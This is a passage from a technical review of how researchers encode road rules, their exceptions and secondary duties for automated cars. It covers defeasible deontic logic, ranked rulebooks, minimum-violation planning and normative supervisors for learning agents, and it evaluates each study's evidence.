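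The formula can also give the wrong result after the ambulance has passed. Suppose the car has moved three metres beyond the line and the light is still red. The ambulance is no longer behind the car, and the car is no longer within a metre of the line, so both alternatives are false and the monitor reports a violation even though the car did what it should. The simple "unless" rule for the van has the same fault. It doesn't show in the paper's example because the light has turned green by the end.

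The system is too slow to run continuously in a moving car. Evaluating a rule took about 2.7 seconds on average, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 38 metres in that time. Manas and Paschke suggest running the exception check only when there is a reason to, such as a nearby priority vehicle. They also assume that the car has correctly identified the exceptional situation, but doing so is a large part of the problem on a real road.

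### Checking exceptions afterwards

Software can also apply exceptions after a vehicle has acted. In *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) encoded the Highway Code's junction rules in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can translate into the programming language Prolog. They tested the rules in a simple simulation with three roads and two junctions. Programs called monitors record every possible violation, and others, called validators, then determine whether an exception applies or the violation is punishable.

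For the solid line, this would mean recording every crossing and its circumstances, and deciding later which crossings were lawful. The record would be useful if the car had misjudged the exception. But the car would still have to apply the exceptions while driving, or it would never pass the van.

### Words that need a number

Legal terms such as "safe" and "necessary" have open texture, meaning their wording does not settle every case, so somebody has to turn them into tests that software can carry out.

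"Stationary" is harder to define than it looks. Under Manas and Paschke's threshold, a van rolling at 0.2 metres per second counts as moving, so the exception for stationary vehicles would not cover it. The threshold also doesn't include how long a vehicle has been stopped. A van in a queue at traffic lights therefore counts as stationary, just like one with a dead engine, but drivers should not cross a solid line to jump the queue.

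The definition of "necessary" has to exclude passing the queue, and it needs at least two tests. The first is whether the car can pass without crossing the line and, if not, how far it must cross. To pass the van, it must cross by only 0.8 metres. The second is whether the car could wait instead, and for how long. The British regulations set no waiting time for solid lines, but they do set one for certain level crossings, where the driver of an abnormally large or slow vehicle must telephone for permission to cross. If the phone rings for two minutes and nobody answers, the driver may cross at times when trains do not normally run. A designer could choose a similar limit for waiting behind a van, but would have to justify it.

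Whether it is safe to cross the line depends mainly on how far the car can see. If the automated car spends six seconds over the line at 30 km/h, it covers 50 metres. An oncoming car at 96 km/h, the usual British limit on a single carriageway, covers 160 metres in the same time. The automated car needs at least 210 metres of clear road when it pulls out, not counting any safety margin. Passing at half the speed would take twice as long and require 370 metres, so driving more slowly does not always make the manoeuvre safer. The Hong Kong Transport Department explains that double white lines are for places where the driver's view is limited, and on such roads the car may rarely see far enough to use an exception.

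The British regulations also apply different tests of safety to broken and solid lines. Where the nearer line is broken, they warn drivers not to cross unless they see that it is safe, but the exceptions for a solid line require that crossing actually be safe. Read literally, those exceptions don't cover a car whose sensors miss an oncoming motorcycle, however reasonable its calculation was.

"Obstruction" is vaguer than "stationary vehicle" because it could include a fallen branch, a flooded patch or a group of people. The British exception instead lists particular road users, which makes it easier to encode but narrower.

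Researchers have set thresholds in several ways. According to Manas and colleagues' survey, Maierhofer and colleagues worked with legal experts to interpret Germany's requirement of a "sufficient" following distance, using court decisions and the rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h. At 100 km/h, the rule gives 50 metres, or 1.8 seconds, while the Highway Code's two-second gap is 56 metres. McLachlan and colleagues instead followed enforcement practice and allowed cars to exceed speed limits by 5%.

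Yu and colleagues used data from hundreds of lane changes to estimate how far a car typically has to move sideways before it interferes with others. This gives a realistic number, but if many drivers habitually break a rule, their habits could become the standard for complying with it.

The resulting definitions need testing against real traffic, whatever method produced them. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) checked their rules for dual carriageways against a public dataset, which helped them find errors in how they had defined the conditions.

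### Cases outside the list

Written exceptions cover the cases that legislators thought of. If the van's driver gets out and pushes it at walking pace, the van is no longer stationary, and the exceptions for slow-moving traffic cover only bicycles, horses and road maintenance vehicles. They don't cover a tractor at 10 mph either. Legislators can extend the list, but not in time to help a car already on the road. In England, they added electric scooters taking part in official trials to the exception for slow bicycles in July 2020.

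The exception for circumstances outside the driver's control might cover a fallen branch, and perhaps the van that its driver is pushing. Such general wording makes the list less likely to miss a deserving case, but it gives the software nothing specific to detect, so the designer has to predict how a court would read the exception.

An exception also provides no way to measure how serious an excess is, such as when the car needs to cross the line by 0.8 metres but crosses by 2. It doesn't specify what the car should do once it has gone beyond the exception's terms, either. If the car is still over the line 300 metres after the van, with its own lane free, the British rule contains only the duty the car is already breaking. The designer still has to decide how quickly the car should return, whether it should slow down first, and what it should do if an oncoming driver has had to brake.

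## Road rules in defeasible deontic logic

The British rule on solid lines has exceptions but doesn't say what a car should do after crossing a line when no exception applies. Defeasible deontic logic lets a designer put the prohibition, its exceptions and a duty to return into one set of rules. "Defeasible" means that a conclusion stands only until a stronger rule or a contrary fact defeats it. In classical logic, new facts can add conclusions but not remove them, so the designer has to write every exception into the original rule.

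### Facts, rules and priorities

*Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012) defines a theory in this logic as a set of facts, a set of rules and a superiority relation. Facts are statements the software takes as given, such as "a stationary vehicle is blocking the lane". Each rule links conditions to a conclusion. The superiority relation lists which rule takes precedence when two rules with opposite conclusions both apply.

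Rules differ in strength. Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues, who encoded Queensland's overtaking rules, illustrate this with motorbikes in a paper in Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer's *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2022):

- A strict rule, written →, has no exceptions. Every motorbike is a vehicle.
- A defeasible rule, written ⇒, gives way to contrary evidence. A motorbike may normally "edge filter", or ride past slow traffic along the edge of the road.
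- A defeater, written ⇝, blocks a conclusion without proving its opposite. If the rider lacks the required licence, the software can no longer conclude that he may edge filter, but the defeater alone doesn't establish that he may not.

The deontic part adds O for obligation and P for express permission.

### Proving a conclusion

To prove that the car must not cross the line, the software needs a rule with that conclusion whose conditions all hold. It must then check every opposing rule, including any that permits crossing. It sets aside an opposing rule if one of that rule's conditions does not hold, or if a stronger rule supporting the prohibition also applies. If any opposing rule remains, the software does not conclude that crossing is prohibited.

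When two opposing rules both apply and neither is superior, the software derives neither conclusion. This is cautious, but a car at a junction needs a decision, so whoever encodes the rules must rank enough of them to settle the conflicts that matter.

### The solid line as a set of rules

For the stalled van, two rules and one priority are enough to start with:

r1: ⇒ O(not across) ⊗ O(return) ⊗ O(stop and report)

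r2: blocked, clear ⇒ P(across)

r2 > r1

The symbol ⊗ is the compensation operator, which Governatori and Rotolo introduced in 2006. In r1, it means that the car must not be across the line and, if it violates this obligation, must return to its lane. If the car fails to return, it must stop and report. Rule r1 has no conditions, so it always applies. In r2, "blocked" means that a stationary vehicle is in the car's lane, and "clear" means that the car can see enough empty road to pass it. The last line gives r2 priority.

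If there is no obstruction, "blocked" does not hold, so r2 does not apply and nothing attacks r1. The software therefore derives O(not across). The car complies by staying in its lane, so the rest of the chain stays inactive.

When there is an obstruction and the road is clear, both rules apply. Rule r2 successfully attacks the prohibition because nothing beats r2, so O(not across) no longer follows. Rule r1 attacks the permission, but r2 is stronger, so the software derives P(across). If the car crosses, it violates nothing and incurs no duty under the chain.

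*Obstruction and oncoming traffic.* "Clear" does not hold, r2 drops out and the prohibition stands. The car has to wait behind the van.

The car is already across the line without permission, and its own lane is free. The software derives O(not across) as before, but this time the facts show a violation, so it also derives O(return). If the car does not return, O(stop and report) follows. The original obligation remains in force, so the software still records the breach after the car has repaired it.

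In temporal logic, adding a return rule to "never cross" changed nothing, because a drive passes or fails as a whole. In defeasible deontic logic, the software lists the obligations that hold given the present facts, and having broken "never cross" is one of the conditions that trigger the obligation to return.

The example needs a deadline before a car could use it. When the car crosses the line, it has not yet returned. If the software records this as the fact "not returned", the duty to stop and report starts immediately, along with the duty to return. The designer has to choose a deadline, say four seconds, and add the fact only if the car has still not returned by then.

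Lawful passes also end in a reported violation, as they did under the simple "unless" formula, but here the software derives a duty to return. The designer can remove the false report by adding a permission for a car that crossed lawfully and is still within its four seconds, together with an ordinary duty to return.

An oncoming car might also appear when the automated car is halfway past. "Clear" becomes false, the permission lapses, and the chain requires the car to return to its lane, where the van is. A defeater can prevent this:

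d1: vehicle alongside ⇝ O(not return)

It blocks the duty to return while the van is alongside, without requiring the car to stay out. The duty to stop and report doesn't arise either, because it depends on an unfulfilled duty to return. But the car is now in breach and has no instruction, so this encoding also needs a separate rule for passes that become unsafe midway.

### The Queensland overtaking studies

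Bhuiyan and colleagues encoded Queensland's overtaking rules in the logic by hand. They first split each rule into atoms, short statements that are either true or false. The atoms follow five grammatical patterns. For instance, "the driver can safely overtake the vehicle" becomes driver_CanSafelyOvertake_vehicle. They then identified what each rule requires, forbids or permits, wrote the rule in if-then form and added priorities.

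The volume edited by Borges and colleagues encodes Rule 141, which restricts overtaking on the left, as one prohibition and seven permissions for cases such as bicycle riders, multi-lane roads, stationary vehicles and vehicles signalling a right turn. Because the permissions are separate rules, a designer can add another exception without rewriting the prohibition.

The team defined "safely" outside the logic, using 694 predefined queries and a database of the car's behaviour and surroundings with 63 classes of object and 96 properties. To decide whether an atom is true, the system looks up facts such as speed and position and applies calculations from traffic research, for example a formula for safe distance. A reasoning program called Turnip then takes the true atoms and the encoded rules and works out whether the manoeuvre is permitted.

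A driving simulator at Queensland University of Technology supplied the data, recording the vehicles and the road every 0.05 seconds. The system classified every recorded moment of the 11.1-second manoeuvre as legal except one. At 5.9 seconds the car failed to keep a safe distance from an approaching vehicle, which made the whole manoeuvre illegal.

The team's printed encodings contain exceptions but no secondary duties. Both papers mention compensatory obligations as part of the logic, yet none of the printed rules uses ⊗. The closest is a part of rule 144 that forbids drivers to return to the marked lane until they are far enough past the other vehicle, but it governs how they complete an overtaking manoeuvre, and no breach triggers it. At 5.9 seconds the system can therefore label the car's action illegal, but it has no rule about whether the car should then carry on or fall back.

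To evaluate the system, the team designed 40 manoeuvres, five for each of eight traffic scenarios. In each scenario, two manoeuvres were clearly legal or illegal and three were borderline. For example, if the calculated safe distance was 10 metres, a borderline case might use 9 or 11 metres, and a clear case might use 1 or 20. Thirty-two licensed drivers, eight of them driving instructors who served as experts, watched videos of the manoeuvres and made 400 judgements.

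On average, participants agreed with the system about legality in 85% of clear cases and 59% of borderline ones. The corresponding figures for why a manoeuvre was illegal were 86% and 59%. The raw counts for legality give similar rates, with 27 disagreements in 160 judgements of clear cases and 95 in 240 of borderline ones.

The result for the borderline cases was not far above the 50% that guessing would produce, and Bhuiyan and colleagues take this as a sign that those cases really were borderline. They may be right, but slightly wrong thresholds could have produced the same figure. The experiment therefore gives some support to the encoding for cases well away from the thresholds, but provides little evidence about whether the thresholds are right.

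The participants' judgments were also an uncertain standard. Some participants, including instructors, called a manoeuvre illegal because the car overtook on the left, although Queensland allows that. The team attributes such disagreements to poor knowledge of the rules and the difficulty of judging from video. If so, the agreement figures don't measure the system's legal accuracy very well, and could overstate or understate it.

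The team argues that every formalisation lacks a "gold standard" because only the courts can interpret Australian law with authority. Traffic lawyers could still have checked the encodings, and their answers would have been more informative than those of drivers who misremembered the rule.

### Time and responsibility

*Formalise Regulations for Autonomous Vehicles with Right-Open Temporal Deontic Defeasible Logic* (Chan, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends a version of the logic that already included time. It adds right-open intervals, which need no specified end, so a vehicle can reason about an event without knowing when it will end. A car that comes up behind a stalled van needs this because it cannot know when the van will move.

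The designer would have to leave the obstruction open-ended but put a limit on the duty to return. Without one, a car that stayed over the line would never miss a deadline, and the chain would never reach "stop and report".

Chan and colleagues also use directed obligations, which name the person in charge of an event even when someone else carries it out. They want vehicles to detect misbehaviour by passengers as well as follow traffic law, and they use the Highway Code as their example. Directed obligations would also be useful after the collision at the crossing, where a remote assistant might phone the police while the company that runs the car remains responsible for making sure the call happens. O(stop and report) in r1 doesn't name anyone as responsible.

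### The Rules of the Road Advisor

Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022), in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, covered far more of a traffic code with a much simpler method. They analysed all 307 rules of the Highway Code by hand and wrote 313 rules in Prolog for a program called the Rules of the Road Advisor. They left out rules that make no sense for an automated car, such as the one against wearing tinted glasses in poor visibility, and split others into several parts.

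Each Prolog rule lists a context (normal driving or an emergency), the beliefs and intentions that make it relevant, and the resulting actions. It labels legally binding actions "must" and recommended ones "should". The car sends its beliefs and intentions, and the program returns the actions from every rule whose conditions are among them. For example, when a car leaves a foggy area with its fog lights on, the program responds that the car must switch them off.

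A query about a red light took about a millisecond on a desktop computer. That is much faster than Manas and Paschke's exception check, but the tasks differ because the Advisor receives its beliefs as input.

The Advisor isn't defeasible, because within one context an extra belief can only add actions to the list. If the program had a rule "must not cross the solid line", that instruction would stay on the list when a van blocked the lane, unless the rule's conditions included "lane not blocked". Collenette and colleagues found an implicit hierarchy in the Highway Code, in which police directions override temporary signs, which override permanent signs, which override everyday rules. They did not model it explicitly, and the program does not check for conflicts.

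Collenette and colleagues reply that the Advisor informs the car, and the car's own software decides what to do. If a "must" conflicts with a "should", the car can follow the "must", and if two recommendations conflict, it can choose between them. This doesn't resolve the conflict when a police officer waves the car through a red light, since both instructions have legal force. The researchers add that there are few enough "must" rules to make checking them for consistency practical.

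They tested the Advisor in a simple grid-like simulation with a traffic light, a slow vehicle to overtake and a right turn across traffic. One simulated driver followed all the advice. Another, called "morally bankrupt", followed only the "must" actions and otherwise tried to finish as fast as possible. It overtook the slow vehicle safely but never moved back to the left lane, because the Highway Code only recommends doing so. It also made its right turn in front of oncoming traffic.

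Three scenarios can't show how the Advisor would perform in real traffic, but they do show how much a car's behavior can depend on whether a rule is labeled an obligation or a recommendation. The return to the left lane was an ordinary step at the end of overtaking, not a response to a breach. But a car that ignored recommendations would also drop a secondary duty if the traffic code expressed that duty as a "should".

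### Excuses and penalties in Logical English

In the junction simulation by Sartor and colleagues, the validators classify a recorded violation as "mitigated" if the vehicle had permission to enter the junction and as "punishable" if it did not. An ambulance and an ordinary car that pass a red light both set off the monitor, but only the car's violation is punishable.

The word "mitigated" covers two different things here. An ambulance with a legal exemption falls under an exception and breaks no rule. Sartor and colleagues also mention a driver who speeds because of a medical emergency and is let off the fine. That driver broke a rule that applied to him, so his is a justified violation. Their printed test checks only whether the vehicle had permission, so it would classify the speeding driver as punishable unless someone added the medical emergency as another permission.

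Sartor and colleagues call the penalty for a punishable violation a reparation, such as £100 and three penalty points for ignoring a traffic sign. Paying a fine is a secondary duty because it arises from a breach, but it falls on a person or company some time later and does not get the car out of the junction. An automated car also has no driver who decided to take the risk. Sartor and colleagues expect liability at high levels of automation to fall mostly on manufacturers and programmers. They leave for future work how such a car should behave where a human driver might choose to break the rule.

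### What the logic depends on

All of these systems reason from facts that other software supplies. Sartor and colleagues assume that sensor readings are correct, and Collenette and colleagues assume that the car reports its situation truthfully, though they say that faulty sensors need further study. In the solid-line example, if the car fails to establish that the road is clear, r2 doesn't apply and the car waits. But if the car overlooks an oncoming motorcycle and reports "clear", the software validly derives permission to drive into the motorcycle's path.

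A project at the German Aerospace Center shows how many facts a full code would need. In the volume edited by Borges and colleagues, Westhofen and colleagues describe working with a vehicle manufacturer and a law firm on more than 160 German rules relevant to motorway driving. They formalised 111 of these rules in a different logic, which took more than 600 terms. They assumed the car could observe about half of the terms directly, and they could not fully define nearly 60 of the rest. Only 62% of the formalised rules were complete.

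The project dealt with vague terms by writing each rule twice. One version holds only when the car has definitely complied, and the other only when it has definitely broken the rule, so some cases are undecided. A designer adding secondary duties would have to choose which version to base them on. If a duty started only after a definite violation, the car would do nothing about doubtful ones. If it started whenever compliance was uncertain, the car would sometimes "repair" lawful driving.

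Encoding by hand also introduces errors. Queensland's rule 141 lets a driver overtake a stationary vehicle on the left if it is safe. The printed encoding requires that the driver can do so safely in a marked lane, a condition that the law does not attach to this exception. Read literally, the encoding would forbid a lawful pass on a road without lane markings. The motorbike example in the same paper also contains an error, because it gives priority to the rule that motorbikes may edge filter and then states that the vehicle may not. The team acknowledges that terms and conditions are hard to identify completely. It cites earlier work by Witt and colleagues in which coders formalised the same text in very different ways, but agreed much more when they shared a method and naming conventions.

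Large language models might take over some of this work. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) compares how well different models translate legal texts into this logic. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) has a model turn a traffic rule into a Prolog program in four stages. It also reports that no fully automated process yet turns the raw text of traffic rules into logic that is ready for use.

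Even with a perfect encoding of the rules, the planner would still have to choose a manoeuvre. O(return) requires the car to be back in its lane, but a sharp swerve and a gentle two-second return both fulfil that duty. If every available path breaks some obligation, the logic can identify which ones each path breaks, but the priority r2 > r1 doesn't help to choose between the paths. It settles which rule applies, not whether half a metre over the line is worse than passing too close to the van, so the planner needs some other way to compare the breaches. Collenette and colleagues deliberately kept advice separate from driving decisions so that regulators could check the rules without seeing a manufacturer's code.

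## Ranking rules and breaking the least important

The planner could compare those breaches if its designers had ranked the rules by importance. When every available path breaks a rule, the car takes the path that violates the most important rules least. Engineers call this minimum-violation planning. For the stalled van, the designers only have to decide how the rule on solid lines ranks against making progress and against keeping clear of the van, without having to add exceptions such as "unless a stationary vehicle blocks the lane".

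### From a golf cart to rulebooks

*Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) treated the problem as one of control, in which a vehicle that cannot satisfy its whole specification must find a path that satisfies the most important parts. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) presented a method that samples many possible paths and works out which safety rules to break when the vehicle cannot otherwise reach its destination. In a test, a Yamaha golf cart fitted with cameras and laser range-finders used the method to overtake a stalled vehicle and then returned to its lane, although the quickest route to its goal would have cut through the oncoming lane.

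In 2015, Chris Gerdes and Sarah Thornton of Stanford University used a double yellow line to illustrate a choice that designers face. Designers can treat the line as a constraint, so that a car stuck behind an obstruction can never cross it, or as a cost, so that the car can cross when the benefit is large enough.

Four years later, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues gave ranked rules a general mathematical form in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). They worked at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company owned by Aptiv, and wrote that nuTonomy's cars used rulebooks, though their published examples are simplified.

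### How a rulebook compares two drives

A rulebook is a finite set of rules with an order of priority, which may leave some pairs of rules unranked. It is used to compare realisations. A realisation is one way the whole scene could unfold, including the movements of everyone else on the road. Each rule r assigns a realisation x a number r(x), which is zero if x complies fully and larger the worse the violation.

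Realisation x is at least as good as realisation y if:

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y)

The planner may prefer a drive that does worse than another on some rule only if it does better on a more important one. If every rule ranks strictly above or below every other, the planner compares the drives on the top rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order because dictionaries order words the same way, letter by letter.

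Censi and colleagues deliberately left out the concept of an infeasible path. When all the options are bad, the planner can still choose the least bad one, whereas a planner with hard limits would return no plan.

The measure of violation needs as much care as the ranking. If a rule scores a drive 0 when the car never exceeds a 45 km/h limit and 1 when it does, a car that has exceeded the limit once cannot improve its score by slowing down. Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the time spent above the limit instead, or multiplying that time by the largest excess. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid hitting someone will still brake.

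### Wait, cross or squeeze past

Suppose the oncoming lane is empty when the automated car comes up behind the van. The car has three options. It can wait five minutes for the van to move. It can pass with 0.5 metres of clearance, which puts it 0.8 metres over the line, as before. Or it can pass with 0.1 metres of clearance, which puts it 0.4 metres over.

| Rule and measure of violation | Wait | Cross | Squeeze past |
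|---|---|---|---|
| Collision: energy transferred | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Progress: seconds stopped behind the van | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Clearance: shortfall from 0.5 metres | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Solid line: furthest distance over, in metres | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

With the rules ranked in the order of the table, the planner chooses crossing. All three options tie on collisions, waiting does worse on progress, and squeezing past does worse on clearance, so the planner never compares the distances over the line. If the line ranks above clearance, the planner chooses squeezing past, because that puts the car 0.4 metres over the line instead of 0.8. If the line also ranks above progress, the car waits for as long as the van stays there.

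The designers might also leave the clearance and line rules unranked against each other. Crossing the line and squeezing past then both rank above waiting, but neither ranks above or equal to the other. Censi and colleagues consider such gaps useful because a specification can leave open whatever its designers don't care about. But the car has to do one or the other, so the group's developers fill the gaps until the order is complete.

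One way to do this is to rank the two rules equally and add up their weighted violations. In this example, equal weights produce another tie because both options score 0.8, but even a slight change to either weight breaks it. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) combines the two methods by sorting rules into priority levels and giving each rule a weight. Manas and colleagues describe a similar scheme by Xiao and colleagues, in which the designers sort rules into ranked classes so that any two rules can be compared.

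Any of the three options can therefore be the best choice, depending on who sets the ranking. Censi and colleagues would ideally have national regulators set the main priorities after public debate and let developers decide the rest. They proved that adding a priority between unranked rules, merging rules of equal rank, or adding a new rule at the bottom never reverses a strict preference already in the rulebook. A manufacturer that made only these changes could complete a regulator's rulebook without overriding it.

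Another of their examples shows how much can depend on the ranking. A car cannot stop in time and will hit either an obstacle in its own lane or an oncoming vehicle in the other. The rulebook ranks avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding collisions that others cause, so the car hits the obstacle. Because the ranking is strict, the car must avoid a slight collision that would be its fault even if that means having a severe one that would not. A manufacturer worried about lawsuits might want that order, but the people in the more severe collision probably would not.

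### When a tiny gain decides

Strict priority also causes trouble in ordinary driving, such as when a stopped van blocks the lane. If making progress ranks above not crossing the line, the car will cross to save even one second, although the van is about to move. If not crossing the line ranks higher, the car will wait for as long as the van stays there. Most drivers would wait a little and then cross, but neither ranking produces that behaviour if every second of delay counts as breaking the progress rule.

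Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) compare two paths in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*. The first path violates the more important rule by 3.005 and the less important rule by 100. The second violates them by 3.006 and 2. Lexicographic order prefers the first path, although a difference of 0.001 hardly matters. They therefore sort the violations of each rule into numbered intervals and compare only the interval numbers. If 3.005 and 3.006 fall in the same interval, the paths tie on the more important rule, and the second path is chosen because it violates the less important rule by less.

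Intervals also make the computation easier. The planner writes each rule's interval number in binary and joins these into one long number, with the most important rule first. The path with the smallest number is the best under the ranking, so an ordinary optimiser can search for it.

Halder and colleagues illustrate the method with a broken-down vehicle, ranking avoiding collisions first, making progress second and staying in lane third. A path that passes the vehicle and returns to the lane has interval numbers of 0, 1 and 1, which combine to a score of 5. A path that passes and stays out of the lane scores 6. A path that stays in the lane makes little progress and scores 20, and a path that hits the vehicle scores 48.

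The usual robustness measure gives the same score to the two cars that were both 0.8 metres over the line, even though one returns and the other stays out, so Halder and colleagues add a term for how long the violation lasts. With a planning horizon of three seconds and a weight of 1 on time, the car that steadily returns within a second has a violation of 0.8, and the car that drifts back to 0.5 metres over and stays there has a violation of 1.5. The planner now selects the path that returns, but it does so because of the measure, not because the breach triggers a duty.

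When an ambulance approached from behind in simulation, the car left the road to make way and failed to return to its lane if it used a measure based on time alone, but moved aside and came back quickly if it used the combined measure.

The main test used 12 ranked rules and 1,750 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection for testing motion planners. The baseline was the standard procedure for ranked goals, which optimises the top rule, fixes the result and moves on to the next. The baseline found no solution in 51.3% of the scenarios. In the others, the two methods produced paths of nearly equal quality, but the baseline took 4.9 seconds on average and the new method took 0.38 seconds. The new method also did at least as well as each of five other optimisers in 74% to 93% of scenarios.

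These figures show that the method is good at minimising ranked violations, but they don't measure whether the resulting driving is safe or lawful. The baseline's failure rate may partly reflect how the researchers built it, since they used their own sampling optimiser and discarded every sample that missed the fixed results. Even 0.38 seconds on a workstation is longer than the planner's 0.2-second time step, and the method has not yet been tested on real roads.

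Intervals also don't eliminate the oversensitivity, because two nearly identical violations can still fall on either side of a boundary. In a separate experiment with 10,000 artificial problems, finer intervals brought the results closer to the strict lexicographic order that caused the oversensitivity. Coarser intervals let the planner break an important rule somewhat more for the benefit of a lesser one, so somebody has to decide how much more is acceptable for each rule.

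The 12 rules also show how hard it is to settle on one ranking. In the example of the broken-down van, progress ranks above staying in lane. In the list of 12, staying in lane comes sixth and keeping to the schedule comes last, so a car that followed the list strictly would wait behind the van. The list also still has exceptions. For example, its rule on following distance does not apply for about two seconds after another driver cuts in.

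### Ranking paths before the outcome is known

The table for the stalled van assumes that the car knows how each option will turn out. In reality, the van's driver might step out or a motorcycle might appear. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, adapts rulebooks to this situation. For each path, a rule now has a range of possible violations with probabilities. The designer chooses a way to reduce that range to one number, such as the average or the worst case, and a threshold below which the risk is acceptable. The violation that counts is:

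max(risk − threshold, 0)

All paths below the threshold tie, so the less important rules can decide between them. The threshold has much the same effect as Halder and colleagues' intervals.

Wongpiromsarn proved that the resulting preferences never form a circle, such as preferring path A to B, B to C and C to A. She also proved that any path that scores better than the chosen one under one rule scores worse under another rule that ranks no lower, because it breaks that second rule more badly in at least some possible outcomes. An engineer can therefore explain the choice by pointing to particular rules.

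Her worked example has a car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards people on a pavement 25 metres ahead. The rules rank avoiding pedestrians first, staying in lane second, and traffic flow and comfort last. The car can keep its speed, brake gently, brake hard to a stop, or move one metre out of its lane. Because some pedestrians take braking as an invitation to cross, the probability of a collision is 1% if the car brakes gently and 0.1% if it keeps its speed, though the impact is slower after braking. Braking hard or moving out of the lane avoids a collision.

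Each of the four options in the example can be the best one under the same ranking. If the designer accepts a collision probability of 0.1%, the car keeps its speed. With a stricter limit, it stops or moves over, depending on how far the designer lets it deviate from its lane. If the designer considers only the worst case and sets the threshold just high enough to accept an impact at about 48 km/h, the car brakes gently. The choice of risk measure and threshold can therefore matter as much as the ranking, and a regulator that fixed only the order of the rules would leave much of the decision to the manufacturer.

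The only evidence is this example, which uses probabilities chosen for illustration and has no test set or baseline. It also leaves out oncoming traffic, although in the incident that prompted it, a Tesla in Romania hit an oncoming car after swerving into the opposite lane to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road.

### A controller that runs ten times a second

*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller from the truck automation company Torc Robotics that gives up strict priority for speed. The controller sorts nine families of rules into four tiers: safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. Each tier has its own slack variable, and the weights on the squared slack are 100 million, 100,000, 100 and 1. The controller adds everything into a single problem, which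 it solves every tenth of a second.

Weights this far apart favour the important rules but do not guarantee that they take priority. A comfort violation of 1 unit adds 100 to the penalty, and so does a safety violation of 0.001. The controller will therefore not give up a lot of comfort for a tiny gain in safety, but enough discomfort can outweigh a safety rule.

The team tested the controller in simulation on 150 scenarios from Waymo's public driving data, selected for busy and varied traffic. A separate program scored each drive against 25 rules. Two of these measure how closely the car follows the recorded human driver, so the team reported them separately. On the 16 rules about safety and regulation, the controller complied 93.6% of the time on average and the recorded human 93.7%. A simple reactive controller reached 91.8%. The team's version of PDM-Closed, a planner that simulates 15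 candidate manoeuvres and picks the best, reached 91.5%.

Despite the better average, compliance fell by 2.9 percentage points on keeping off surfaces not meant for driving and by 2.3 points on speed limits, mostly in scenarios where the car strayed far from the human's path. The lead over the other planners is also less impressive than it looks. The scoring program comes from the same rulebook framework as the controller, and the team's version of PDM-Closed left the road in 26% of scenarios, partly because of how the team defined its route.

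Ranking the rules made a small difference. The gap to the human driver grew from 0.04 to 0.91 percentage points when the team gave all four tiers the same weight. It grew to 1.03 when they gave every tier the highest weight, so the benefit came from the order, not from heavy penalties alone.

On a workstation, the controller finished most of its computations within the limit of 90 milliseconds. Half took no more than about 28 milliseconds, and the slowest took 104. About 12% reached the limit, and the car then used the best plan found so far. The controller also records how much it relaxed each rule in every cycle. It relaxed the rule on following the planned route in about 17% of steps and the collision rule in 2.5%. An investigator could use these records to find out which rule the car relaxed and when.

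The controller has no counterpart to 12 of the 25 rules, including those on stop signs and on giving way at crossings. It scored well on some of these because the situations rarely arose or because other rules happened to produce the right behaviour. None of its nine families of rules covers lane markings, so the controller as tested would have no rule against crossing the solid line beside the van.

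## Secondary duties in learning and planning agents

A car can use a measure of how far or how long it is over a line to return to its lane, but that measure cannot make it warn other drivers or call the police. Some researchers therefore write the duty that follows a violation as a separate norm. Most of their work concerns reinforcement learning, and much of it comes from Emery Neufeld, Agata Ciabattoni and colleagues at TU Wien in Vienna.

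Combining a primary norm and its secondary duty in one temporal-logic formula loses the secondary duty, so the Vienna group looked for methods that keep them separate.

### Filtering a trained agent's actions

*A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that checks an agent's options before the agent acts. At each step, the agent sends this supervisor its current situation and available actions. A theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic determines which actions break a norm, and the supervisor removes them. The agent then takes the remaining action with the highest expected reward.

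If every action breaks a norm, the supervisor selects a "lesser evil". It scores each action by subtracting the number of norms the action violates from the number it complies with, then selects the action with the highest score. A secondary duty can affect this score. In the merchant game, a merchant under attack in a dangerous area is already breaking the norm against being there. Unloading its goods satisfies the duty to negotiate and fighting does not, so unloading scores higher.

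The wrong action can also score higher. An action that complies with four norms and violates two gets a score of 2, while an action that complies with one norm and violates one gets 0. The supervisor would choose the first, although it breaks more norms.

The team tested the supervisor on Pac-Man, an arcade game in which the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. After eating a "power pellet", Pac-Man can also eat the ghosts for extra points, but a norm in the "vegan" version prohibits this. Over 100 games without the supervisor, an agent that had learned to hunt ghosts ate an average of 1.7 per game and won 87% of the games. Over 100 games with the supervisor, it ate none and won 92%.

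In a "vegetarian" version that protected only the blue ghost, the agent still ate about one blue ghost in 100 games. This could happen when Pac-Man reached the power pellet and the ghost in the same move. The prohibition applied only to ghosts that were already edible, and this one became edible during the move, so the supervisor did not block the move.

The team used the supervisor's violation reports to find four places in the maze where Pac-Man might be unable to comply. They then added a norm that kept Pac-Man away from those places. In the next 100 games, Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts, and its win rate fell from 94% to 87%.

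### Why a single penalty ignores secondary duties

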